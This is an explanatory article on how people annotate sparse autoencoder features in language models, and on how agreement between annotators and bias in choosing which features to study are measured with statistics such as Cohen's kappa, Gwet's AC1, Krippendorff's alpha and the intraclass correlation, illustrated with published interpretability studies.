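# Human annotation of sparse autoencoder features: disagreement between annotators and bias in choosing which features to study

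## What annotators look at and what they record

Annotators of sparse autoencoder features read the texts that activate a feature and record what it appears to respond to. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into thousands or millions of units, which researchers call features. Annotation is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains trained networks by breaking them into parts a person can understand. Researchers use the annotations to argue, for example, that a model has a feature for Arabic script or that one kind of autoencoder yields clearer features than another. These arguments depend partly on whether other people would interpret the same texts the same way, and partly on whether the few annotated features are typical of the rest.

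A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, with one number per neuron. Interpreting these one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts are present in any one piece of text.

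### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo that packing. Its first layer, the encoder, takes the activation vector $x$ of one token and computes a number for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sum inside the brackets comes to −1.3, the feature is off for that token; if it comes to 4.2, the feature's activation is 4.2. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions of the active features:

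$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Here a feature with activation 4.2 contributes 4.2 times its direction $W^{dec}_i$, and a feature that is off contributes nothing. The full set of $F$ features from one trained autoencoder is its dictionary. (Some papers say "latent" for feature.)

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write as

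$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{dec}_i\|_2\right]$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises activation so that most features are zero on any given token. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for that sparsity.

The researchers choose how many features the dictionary has. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, the dictionary needs more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, concentrating on one with 4,096, and kept finding rarer features as they made the dictionary larger. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic, with fewer than 300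 features active on an average token. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest still had nearly 12 million live features.

Sparse autoencoder features don't come with names. The training loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so training gives each feature just an index number, a direction and a pattern of activation. There is also no list of correct meanings to consult afterwards, a problem that *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists first among the obstacles to checking labels. A person or a program has to look at what activates the feature and propose a meaning.

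### Reading one dashboard

Annotators look at a feature's dashboard. Anthropic published the common dashboard design along with its autoencoders. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Callum McDougall then reproduced it in a tool named SAE Vis, which the public platform Neuronpedia uses to host dashboards for many models. Bricken and colleagues' feature A/1/3450 (model A, dictionary 1, unit 3450) is a convenient example because a program can check its meaning, Arabic script. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, keeps that script in its own blocks.

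An annotator usually starts with the text snippets that activate the feature most strongly, with each token shaded by activation strength. For feature A/1/3450, these snippets are in Arabic script, as are 98% of the tokens that activate the feature above 5. The languages include Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic, so "Arabic script" is a better label than "Arabic".

Texts from lower activation ranges are more mixed. When the Arabic script feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 81% over the whole range. Since Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of the training tokens, 25% is still about 190 times the background rate, but an annotator who saw only these texts might well write a different label or none. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have only one if the annotator reads only the top examples. They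 therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The meaning of weak activations is unsettled. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest that weak activation may indicate a related idea or low confidence, or may result from faults in the dictionary or in the annotator's interpretation.

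Activating texts also don't show where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. In a random sample, A/1/3450 did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature, A/1/3134, was active at exactly those places. "Arabic script" therefore describes the text that activates A/1/3450 well but overstates how much Arabic script the feature covers.

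Annotators next look at the output tokens that the feature promotes. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's remaining output weights gives each token in the vocabulary a score for how much the feature raises or lowers that token's chance of coming next. For feature A/1/3450, most scores are near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and the byte fragments that begin them has much higher scores. The autoencoder's training doesn't use these effects, so they are a partly independent check on a label that an annotator has drawn from the texts.

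The last item is activation frequency, or density, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is above zero. By the figures already given, 81% of the active tokens are in Arabic script, and such tokens are 0.13% of the total, so the feature can be active on at most 0.13/0.81, or about 0.16%, of all tokens. A density of 5% would rule out the label as a full description, because the data does not contain that much Arabic script. For comparison, Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.014% for an Arabic-related feature of the small model GPT-2, and 0.320% for a feature of Gemma 3 270M whose promoted tokens include "MANUAL", "guide" and "handbook".

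Studies differ in what they show annotators. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) showed raters a feature's top 20 activating examples and its approximate effects on output tokens, while *Jumping Ahead* (2024) gave them summary information and examples from the full activation range. A "Yes" to whether a feature is interpretable was therefore based on different evidence in each study.

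### Four things to write down

The most familiar record is a free-text label, a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. Further texts can prove it wrong even if every annotator agrees on it. Labels tend to be very short. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that people had annotated for an earlier project and finds that labels average 2.98 words and that 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. Several are labelled "plural nouns", which can be true of each feature without distinguishing it from the others. The annotator's side notes do separate them, into plural nouns in algebra, in scientific writing and so on.

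An interpretability rating records how clear a feature's meaning seems, not what that meaning is. The raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) chose Yes, Maybe or No for features in random order, without knowing which autoencoder each came from. The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used a scale from 0 to 100, and their mean rating was 52.8 for randomly chosen features and 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. Bricken and colleagues used a 14-point score made up of separate judgments: up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fit it, and 3 for how specific it is. An extra point is available only where the promoted tokens fit imperfectly. One author scored 412 activation intervals this way without knowing which items were neurons. The median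 score was 0 for neurons and 12 for feature intervals.

Ratings are useful for comparing groups of units, such as features and neurons. They cannot establish what a feature means, because two raters may both answer Yes with different meanings in mind. Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that its selection of annotators influenced the results and that a random sample of people would probably produce more variance.

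When a study needs counts, annotators choose a category from a fixed list. Kim and colleagues use five: the label explains the feature well; the label misses a surface pattern, such as a shared suffix; the label misses a shared context, such as a topic; the feature activates on texts with nothing in common; or two features divide one concept at an arbitrary line. Researchers can then report what share of a dictionary has each fault and decide whether to rewrite the labels or retrain the autoencoder. The shares depend on the list, however, because annotators must put even a feature that fits none of the five categories into one of them. Choosing a category can also be difficult. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged the same 40 features and chose the same one of three categories for 70% of them. Their five-point plausibility ratings were within one point of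 each other for 92.5% of the features, though this is much easier to achieve than an exact match.

Prediction is the only one of these tasks with right answers. The annotator gets a label and some unseen texts and says which of them will activate the feature. For example, someone given the label "Arabic script" for feature A/1/3450 would expect it to activate on a line of Urdu verse, and the recorded activations show whether it does. Correct predictions show that the label is informative enough to separate activating texts from the others in the test. For *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 such predictions to check a language model that was doing the same task at scale.

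The result of testing a feature's description also depends on where the test texts come from. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on passages newly written to match their meaning. Eight features had automated interpretability scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero on these passages. The way the passages began may explain this for three of them, but the other five had convincing descriptions and did not respond to new text that fit those descriptions.

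### Language models write the labels and people check them

Current dictionaries are too large to label by hand. Kim and colleagues put the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 features and call manual inspection infeasible at that scale. One person spending five minutes on each live feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would need about 490 years, working 2,000 hours a year. Language models therefore write most labels now, and these are called automated explanations.

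*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with three steps. First, a program runs the model and the autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and stores the activations. A language model then receives 40 activating examples for one feature, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. Finally, a language model uses that description to try to tell activating texts from non-activating ones, which yields a score. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

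The choice of examples affects descriptions written by a model as well as those written by a person. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top examples alone were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature does at lower activations, while sampling evenly across the range sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful. One labelling method on Neuronpedia, *np_max-act-logits*, uses top examples. It supplies 24 tokens around each maximum activation, the token where the maximum falls, and the ten output tokens the feature most promotes.

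People also check the labels that language models write. On the GPT-2 dashboard mentioned above, one model's label is "words related to the Arabic language" and another's is "references to the Arabic language", but the promoted tokens also include "Hebrew", "Persian" and "Hindi", so a reader might ask whether both labels are too narrow. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that visitors can vote on a label or add their own. They can also test the feature on text they type in. This is a loose form of review for a site that now offers search over 50 million features and other vectors.

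Paulo and colleagues checked automated scores against human judgments. Human evaluators compared 81 descriptions with a total of 700 texts and chose among four answers, from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. The best automated score had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their ratings. Kim and colleagues object that using models both to write and to grade labels creates a closed loop, in which an error common to both steps can go unnoticed. Human judgments provide an outside check, but researchers then rely on a few dozen of them to validate scores for millions of features, and any flaw in the human sample carries over to those scores.

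### Two separate sources of error

Different people may judge the same feature differently. The attention-layer study acknowledges that its own ratings were probably overconfident for some features and missed abstract patterns in others. Its two raters inspected 30 features per autoencoder collectively, so their ratings don't show how often they would have disagreed.

The features judged may also not represent the rest. Bricken and colleagues call the Arabic script feature and the others studied with it "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and Templeton and colleagues likewise chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others for their straightforward interpretations. Both teams also analyse randomly sampled features, because even perfect agreement among annotators about the Golden Gate Bridge feature would not show what a typical feature in the dictionary is like.

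Having more annotators judge each feature reveals disagreement but does not reduce bias in which features are studied. Drawing features at random reduces that bias but does not reveal disagreement. If the total number of judgments is fixed, more annotators per feature means fewer features. Suppose a team can collect 200 judgments and about 60% of features are interpretable. If it draws 200 features at random and collects one judgment for each, it can estimate that share with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, but it cannot tell how much the estimate depends on which annotator judged which feature. If two people each judge the same 100 randomly drawn features, the team can measure how often they disagree, but the standard error from sampling features rises to about 4.9 points.

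## How agreement between annotators is calculated

Suppose two annotators have judged the same 100 features, answering Yes or No to whether each one is interpretable. Their raw agreement, $p_o$, is the number of features on which they gave the same answer divided by the total. Very different sets of answers can produce the same figure:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both said Yes | 80 | 42 |
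| Both said No | 4 | 42 |
| Only annotator 1 said Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only annotator 2 said Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |

Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons. People who guess at random agree half the time when there are two equally likely answers but only a third of the time when there are three, so chance produces more agreement in a Yes/No study than in a Yes/Maybe/No study. Guessers also agree more when one answer is common. If two guessers each say Yes to a random 95% of features, they will agree on about 90.5%.

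### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, measures agreement beyond what two annotators would reach by answering independently at their usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of features to which annotator 1 gave answer $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for annotator 2. The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. It suits cases where two annotators choose from a short list of unordered answers, such as Yes or No.

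In Case A, each annotator said Yes to 88 features, so $p_e = 0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.789$ and kappa is $(0.84 - 0.789)/(1 - 0.789)$, or about 0.24. In Case B, each said Yes to 50 features, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.68.

Kappa is lower when most answers are "Yes" because annotators are then likely to agree by chance. If the annotators in Case A had answered at random, with the same proportion of "Yes" answers, they would have agreed on about 79 features. They actually agreed on 84. Each annotator called 12 features uninterpretable, but only 4 of these were the same. In Case B, each annotator called 50 features uninterpretable, and 42 were the same.

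A low kappa does not have to mean that the annotators are less accurate, however. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, analyses two raters whose errors are independent and who are right with fixed probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, whatever the true answer is. Their raw agreement is $a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, which does not depend on how many features are truly interpretable. Their kappa does depend on that share, $P$:

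$$\kappa = \frac{c\,P(1-P)}{c\,P(1-P) + (1-p_o)/2}, \qquad c = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on 82% of features. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the features are interpretable, 0.39 if 90% are, and 0.25 if 95% are. Statisticians call this fall in kappa, which happens even though the annotators agree just as often, the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

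The lower values are still informative. If 95 of 100 features are interpretable, each of these annotators will on average answer "No" correctly for 4.5 features and incorrectly for 9.5. Most of their "No" answers are wrong, even though the annotators are as accurate as before.

### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over it

Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, that changes only the estimate of chance agreement. He assumes that an annotator knows the answer for some features and guesses on the rest. Agreement can then be due to chance only where at least one annotator guesses, and in those cases they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet approximates it from how evenly their answers are spread. With $p$ as the average share of "Yes" answers, the approximation is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Halving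 it gives

$$p_e = 2p(1-p)$$

and the rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. In Case A, $p_e$ is $2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 = 0.211$, so AC1 is $(0.84 - 0.211)/(1 - 0.211)$, or about 0.80. In Case B, $p_e$ is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.68, the same as kappa. For $K$ categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance term as $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$.

The argument for AC1 relies on examples like one from Gwet, in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people (94.4%). Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that uses the raters' pooled answer rates, is −0.03 for this example, meaning that the raters agree less than expected by chance. Gwet considers this description absurd. However, the raters never agreed that anyone belonged to the rarer of the two categories.

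Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that $2p(1-p)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same "Yes" rate will *disagree*. In Case A, this probability is exactly 1 minus the expected agreement in kappa. For a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, even though lopsided answers make agreement easier. AC1 can also be high when the two sets of answers are unrelated. Two annotators who each said Yes to a random 88% of features would have an expected kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.73, not far below the 0.80 in Case A. In Vach and Gerke's more extreme example, two raters who each say Yes 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at that rate, have an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

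Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measures bias against a true value defined by his own model of guessing, so AC1 should be expected to come closer to that value.

Supporters of kappa and of Gwet's AC1 disagree about what a high rate of "Yes" answers means. If annotators say Yes to 88% of features because those features are clear, Gwet's assumption that they rarely guess is reasonable. If they say Yes because they are lenient, it isn't. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which is true. Kappa is the better coefficient for a study that claims annotators can tell interpretable features from uninterpretable ones. Raw agreement already measures how often a second annotator would repeat the first one's answer, so AC1 adds little if the study reports both kappa and raw agreement. Publishing the four counts (both Yes, both No, and each way of disagreeing)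 lets readers calculate any coefficient they prefer. Including more features that deserve a "No" would improve the study more than switching coefficients.

Some researchers report raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. In *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether AI trading agents' successive decisions about a stock were coherent. They agreed on 94.5% of 1,290 pairs, with a kappa of 0.487 and an AC1 of 0.943. On another check, of whether the agents' cited evidence was sound, raw agreement (95.8%) and AC1 (0.947) were only slightly higher, but kappa was 0.895. Liu and colleagues attribute the low kappa partly to the imbalance between categories and partly to disagreements over where "coherent" ends and "partially coherent" begins. The AC1 values alone would not have revealed those disagreements.

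### Ordered answers, several annotators and numerical scores

Statisticians have extended kappa in many directions since 1960, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the results. Weighted kappa is the version for ordered answers such as Yes/Maybe/No or a five-point plausibility rating. Ordinary kappa counts Yes against Maybe as just as bad as Yes against No. Weighted kappa gives each pair of answers a penalty $w_{kl}$, which is zero when they match:

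$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{1k}\,p_{2l}}$$

where $p_{kl}$ is the share of features to which annotator 1 gave answer $k$ and annotator 2 gave answer $l$. The penalty is usually the number of steps between the answers (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). Suppose two annotators agree on 50 Yes, 12 Maybe and 10 No. They split between Yes and Maybe on 16 features, between Maybe and No on 8, and between Yes and No on 4, with each kind of split divided equally between them. Ordinary kappa is 0.50, linear weighted kappa is 0.57 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.65. A study should therefore choose its weights before looking at the ratings and report which it used.

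Fleiss' kappa is for several annotators choosing from an unordered list, such as Kim and colleagues' five kinds of labelling fault. If $r$ annotators judge each of $n$ features and $r_{ik}$ of them give feature $i$ the answer $k$, then

$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

with $p_k$ the share of all answers that are $k$. The left-hand formula counts agreeing pairs of annotators. If three people answer Yes, Yes and No, one of the three pairs agrees, so the feature contributes one third. Artstein and Poesio point out that, despite the name, this coefficient extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa, because it pools everyone's answers to estimate chance.

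A feature may have more than one fault or meaning. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss' kappa to items that belong in several categories at once. It advises calculating a separate kappa for each category, because the overall kappa can obscure a prevalence problem in one of them.

Krippendorff's alpha suits projects in which people label overlapping batches, so that some features get two ratings and others five. It uses disagreement instead of agreement:

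$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same feature, and $D_e$ is the average difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever features they belong to. The difference is 0 or 1 for categories and usually the squared gap for numerical scores, so the same coefficient works for both. The calculation leaves out features with only one rating.

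The prevalence problem also affects alpha. In Case A, alpha is 0.25, almost the same as kappa. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the same responses in six languages. When judging whether responses to advice questions were refusals, two of the models had 99.89% agreement across languages but an alpha of 0.00. When every answer was the same, agreement was 100% but alpha was undefined because $D_e$ was zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both figures and count a judge as reliable only when both are high.

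For numerical scores, such as ratings from 0 to 100 or Bricken and colleagues' 14-point score, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_F}{\sigma^2_F + \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_E}$$

$\sigma^2_F$ is the variance between features, $\sigma^2_A$ is the variance due to some annotators being more lenient than others, and $\sigma^2_E$ is the remaining variance. If these are 300, 100 and 200, the ICC is 300/(300 + 100 + 200) = 0.50. If the ratings are only needed to rank features, and the same people rate every feature, $\sigma^2_A$ can be left out, and the ICC is 300/(300 + 200) = 0.60. If the study uses the average of three annotators' scores, $\sigma^2_A$ and $\sigma^2_E$ are both divided by three, and the ICC is 300/(300 + 100/3 + 200/3) = 0.75. Because the same ratings can produce all three values, a report of "ICC = 0.75" is incomplete unless it states which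 version was used.

The ICC directly estimates reliability, which classical test theory defines as the proportion of variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies that theory to labelling and divides the error into item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and passing influences such as fatigue. A study can separate fatigue from a lasting difference of opinion about a feature only if the same person rates that feature more than once.

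Reliability also depends on the features in the sample, which is the prevalence problem applied to numerical ratings instead of categories. If a study included only clear features and $\sigma^2_F$ fell from 300 to 60, the ICC for a single annotator would fall from 0.50 to 0.17, even if the annotators were just as careful.

### Confidence intervals and verbal bands

A coefficient from a small sample is imprecise. With 40 features, as in *From Input to Output*, and the proportions of Case B, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.45 to 0.91. With the proportions of Case A, the interval is about −0.18 to 0.66. This second interval is rough because, on average, the annotators would both say No to fewer than two features. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws 40 features with replacement from the original 40, recalculates kappa, repeats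 this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results.

These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of features. Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that annotators are also a sample, which earlier variance formulas ignored. An interval calculated from two particular researchers' annotations may therefore be too narrow for a claim about annotators in general.

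Many papers describe kappa using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but thought them useful as a guide. The interval of 0.45 to 0.91 runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". The bands also don't adjust for prevalence, so the annotators who are right 90% of the time have "substantial" agreement when half the features are interpretable and "fair" agreement when 90% are.

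The bands are even less suitable for AC1. Vach and Gerke report that *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied the bands to AC1 and that many others followed. Vach and Gerke reject the practice because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. Case A, for example, would be "fair" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls the practice inappropriate.

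### Comparing free-text labels

With free-text labels, someone must decide whether two labels match before counting agreements. Suppose one annotator writes "plural nouns" and another writes "plural animals" after reading texts in which the feature activates on "dogs", "horses" and "birds". Both labels fit those texts, but only the first implies that the feature will also activate on "tables".

Exact match correctly counts this pair as a disagreement, but it also counts "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" as a disagreement. It can also count a disagreement as agreement, as when two annotators both write "plural nouns" but one means only plurals in algebra. Exact match works best when annotators choose labels from a fixed list, and the ordinary agreement coefficients then apply.

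Embedding similarity accounts for annotators describing the same idea in different words. A language model turns each label into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the labels are, with 1 meaning that the vectors point in the same direction. However, related labels can score high without being equivalent. "Plural nouns" is close in subject to "plural animals" and to its opposite, "singular nouns". There is also no obvious cut-off for a match. Researchers can compare the similarity of labels for the same feature with a baseline from randomly paired labels for different features, but this baseline will be high in a dictionary with many "plural nouns" features.

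A third person acting as judge can see that "plural animals" is a narrower label than "plural nouns". Whether a narrower label counts as a match depends on the study, but a judge who can answer only "equivalent" or "not equivalent" has to decide this alone. It is better to let the judge choose among "same", "one is narrower", "overlapping" and "different". The judge should also rate some pairs of labels that come from different features, without knowing which pairs these are, to show how readily the judge calls any two labels equivalent. Judges also disagree with each other, so a second judge should rate at least some of the pairs, and the agreement between the two judges should be calculated as a coefficient.

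### Agreement is not validity

Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity but warn that "achieving good agreement cannot ensure validity", since two observers can share a prejudice. Two annotators who saw only Arabic-language examples of the Arabic script feature might both label it "Arabic". They would agree perfectly, but their label would wrongly leave out Farsi and Urdu. In Chew and colleagues' terms, this error belongs to the item, and when every annotator makes it, an intraclass correlation includes it in the feature's true score.

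Agreement between annotators puts only loose bounds on their accuracy. Suppose each feature in Case A is either interpretable or not. On the 16 features where the annotators split, exactly one of them is right. On the other 84, they are both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy could be as high as 92% or as low as 8%, and no agreement coefficient can narrow that range without information from outside the ratings.

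Researchers can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. If they told annotators to answer Yes when the same token is highlighted in at least 15 of 20 snippets and No otherwise, kappa would be close to 1, because annotators would only have to count. But annotators would then answer No for a feature that responds to one idea expressed in many different words.

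## How much annotators differ in published studies

Most of the studies compared here report what share of neurons or features people found interpretable. Only one reports how often two people agreed when they judged the same feature independently.

### Two early blinded studies

The earliest study, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a change to a language model's architecture made its neurons easier to interpret. The change, called SoLU, makes neurons with large values suppress neurons with small ones, so values of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. The aim was to make the model more likely to represent each concept with its own neuron.

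The team drew 660 neurons at random. At each of five model sizes, from 1 layer to 64, 60 neurons came from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model. The remaining 60 came from a control model with an extra normalisation step but no SoLU. Some of the authors annotated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. They then had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%.

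One of the three annotators accepted about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of SoLU neurons, so the benefit of SoLU was about 40 percentage points for the first annotator and 20 for the others. The team discussed the difference after unblinding the data and concluded that the first annotator had a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore weak activations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which neurons each person saw. Even if the annotators had divided the 300 ordinary neurons equally, a gap of 20 points would be more than three standard errors.

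Blinding kept the annotators from favouring SoLU, but differences in their standards still affected the comparison. The strict annotator's standard halved the acceptance rate for ordinary neurons but did not change the rate for SoLU neurons. A comparison between two kinds of unit can therefore depend on who rates them, even when the annotators don't know which kind they are rating.

Elhage and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, and these acceptance rates only put limits on how often the annotators could have agreed about individual neurons. If the strict annotator and one of the others had judged the same ordinary neurons, they would have disagreed on at least 20% of them, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.55. On SoLU neurons, where both accepted 60%, their raw agreement could have been anywhere from 20% to 100%.

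Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure because it covers only a neuron's strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues avoided this weakness by scoring intervals from the whole activation range.

The 412 scored intervals came from 162 features and neurons, about 2.5 each. The annotator, Adam Jermyn, interpreted each feature as a whole and then judged its intervals against that interpretation. Scores for the same feature are therefore related, and the sample is effectively smaller than 412. Jermyn had helped write the scoring rubric, so he probably applied it more consistently than a newcomer would have.

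The study had only one annotator, so it cannot show how much the scores depend on him. A second annotator would probably still have rated features well above neurons, because the median scores were 12 for features and 0 for neurons on a 14-point scale. The claim that features are interpretable in absolute terms is less certain. Bricken and colleagues considered features scoring above 8 "quite interpretable", a threshold they describe as very subjective, and a stricter annotator might have placed many more features below it.

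### Raters who each judged different features

Using more raters does not produce an agreement figure unless some of them judge the same features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compares a new type of autoencoder, the gated kind, with a baseline type, and had five raters for one language model and seven for another. The numbers of features show how the researchers divided the work:

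- For Pythia-2.8B, there were autoencoders of both types at three places in each of five layers, which makes 30 combinations. Five raters each judged one feature per combination, for a total of 150 judgments. The study also gives the number of features as 150.
- For Gemma-7B, there were four layers and so 24 combinations. Six raters judged one feature per combination and another rater judged two, for a total of 192 judgments. The number of features is again 192.

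Each feature therefore received one judgment, which was reasonable for comparing the two types of autoencoder. The study covered 342 features, and every rater judged both types at every place in the model, so a rater who was equally lenient towards both would not affect the difference between them. With No scored as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, gated features averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

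The researchers also tested whether the raters differed from each other. For differences in the labels they gave, the p-value was 0.13 among the Pythia raters, 0.03 among the Gemma raters and 0.01 for both models together. The combined test is harder to interpret because some raters saw a larger share of Gemma features than others. Three further tests of whether raters differed in how much they preferred gated features gave p-values of 0.05, 0.71 and 0.76. The researchers describe the evidence as "weakly suggesting" that raters differed, which seems right, since a Bonferroni correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008.

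Even strong results on these tests would show only that some raters were more lenient than others. They would not show whether two raters would agree about a particular feature. To see why, suppose that rater $j$ gives feature $i$ the score

$$y_{ij} = \mu + F_i + A_j + E_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $F_i$ is how clear the feature is, $A_j$ is how lenient the rater is, and $E_{ij}$ is whatever else affected this rater's judgment of this feature. If only one person rates each feature, $F_i$ and $E_{ij}$ always appear together. An unusually high score could mean that the feature is clear or that this rater happened to see a pattern others would miss.

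To calculate the intraclass correlation, researchers need a separate estimate of the variance of $F_i$. In the earlier example, the variances were 300 for features, 100 for annotators and 200 for the remainder, giving an intraclass correlation of 0.50. If each feature had only one rating, researchers could estimate the annotator variance of 100 from differences between the annotators' averages, but they could estimate only the sum of the other two variances, 500. The intraclass correlation could then be anything from 0 to 0.83.

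The same problem affects Yes/No answers. Suppose two annotators each judge a different random set of 100 features and each say Yes to 60. If they judged a shared set and each still said Yes to 60%, they could agree on every feature or on as few as 20%, so kappa could be anywhere from −0.67 to 1.

A later comparison of JumpReLU autoencoders with two other types, gated and TopK, closely followed the gated study's procedure. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, making 405 judgments in total. The similarity to the earlier procedure suggests that the raters saw different features from a given autoencoder, but the description doesn't confirm this. Ratings were similar for all three types, and the results include no figure for agreement between raters.

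The confidence intervals in that comparison were also calculated as if the judgments were independent, but the 135 judgments for each type of autoencoder came from five people who made 27 each. If differences in leniency accounted for 5% of the variance, the true variance of the share of Yes answers would be $1 + 26 \times 0.05 = 2.3$ times the calculated one, and the interval should be about 1.5 times as wide. This mainly affects the absolute share of interpretable features, because the same five people rated all three types and consistent leniency largely cancels out when the types are compared.

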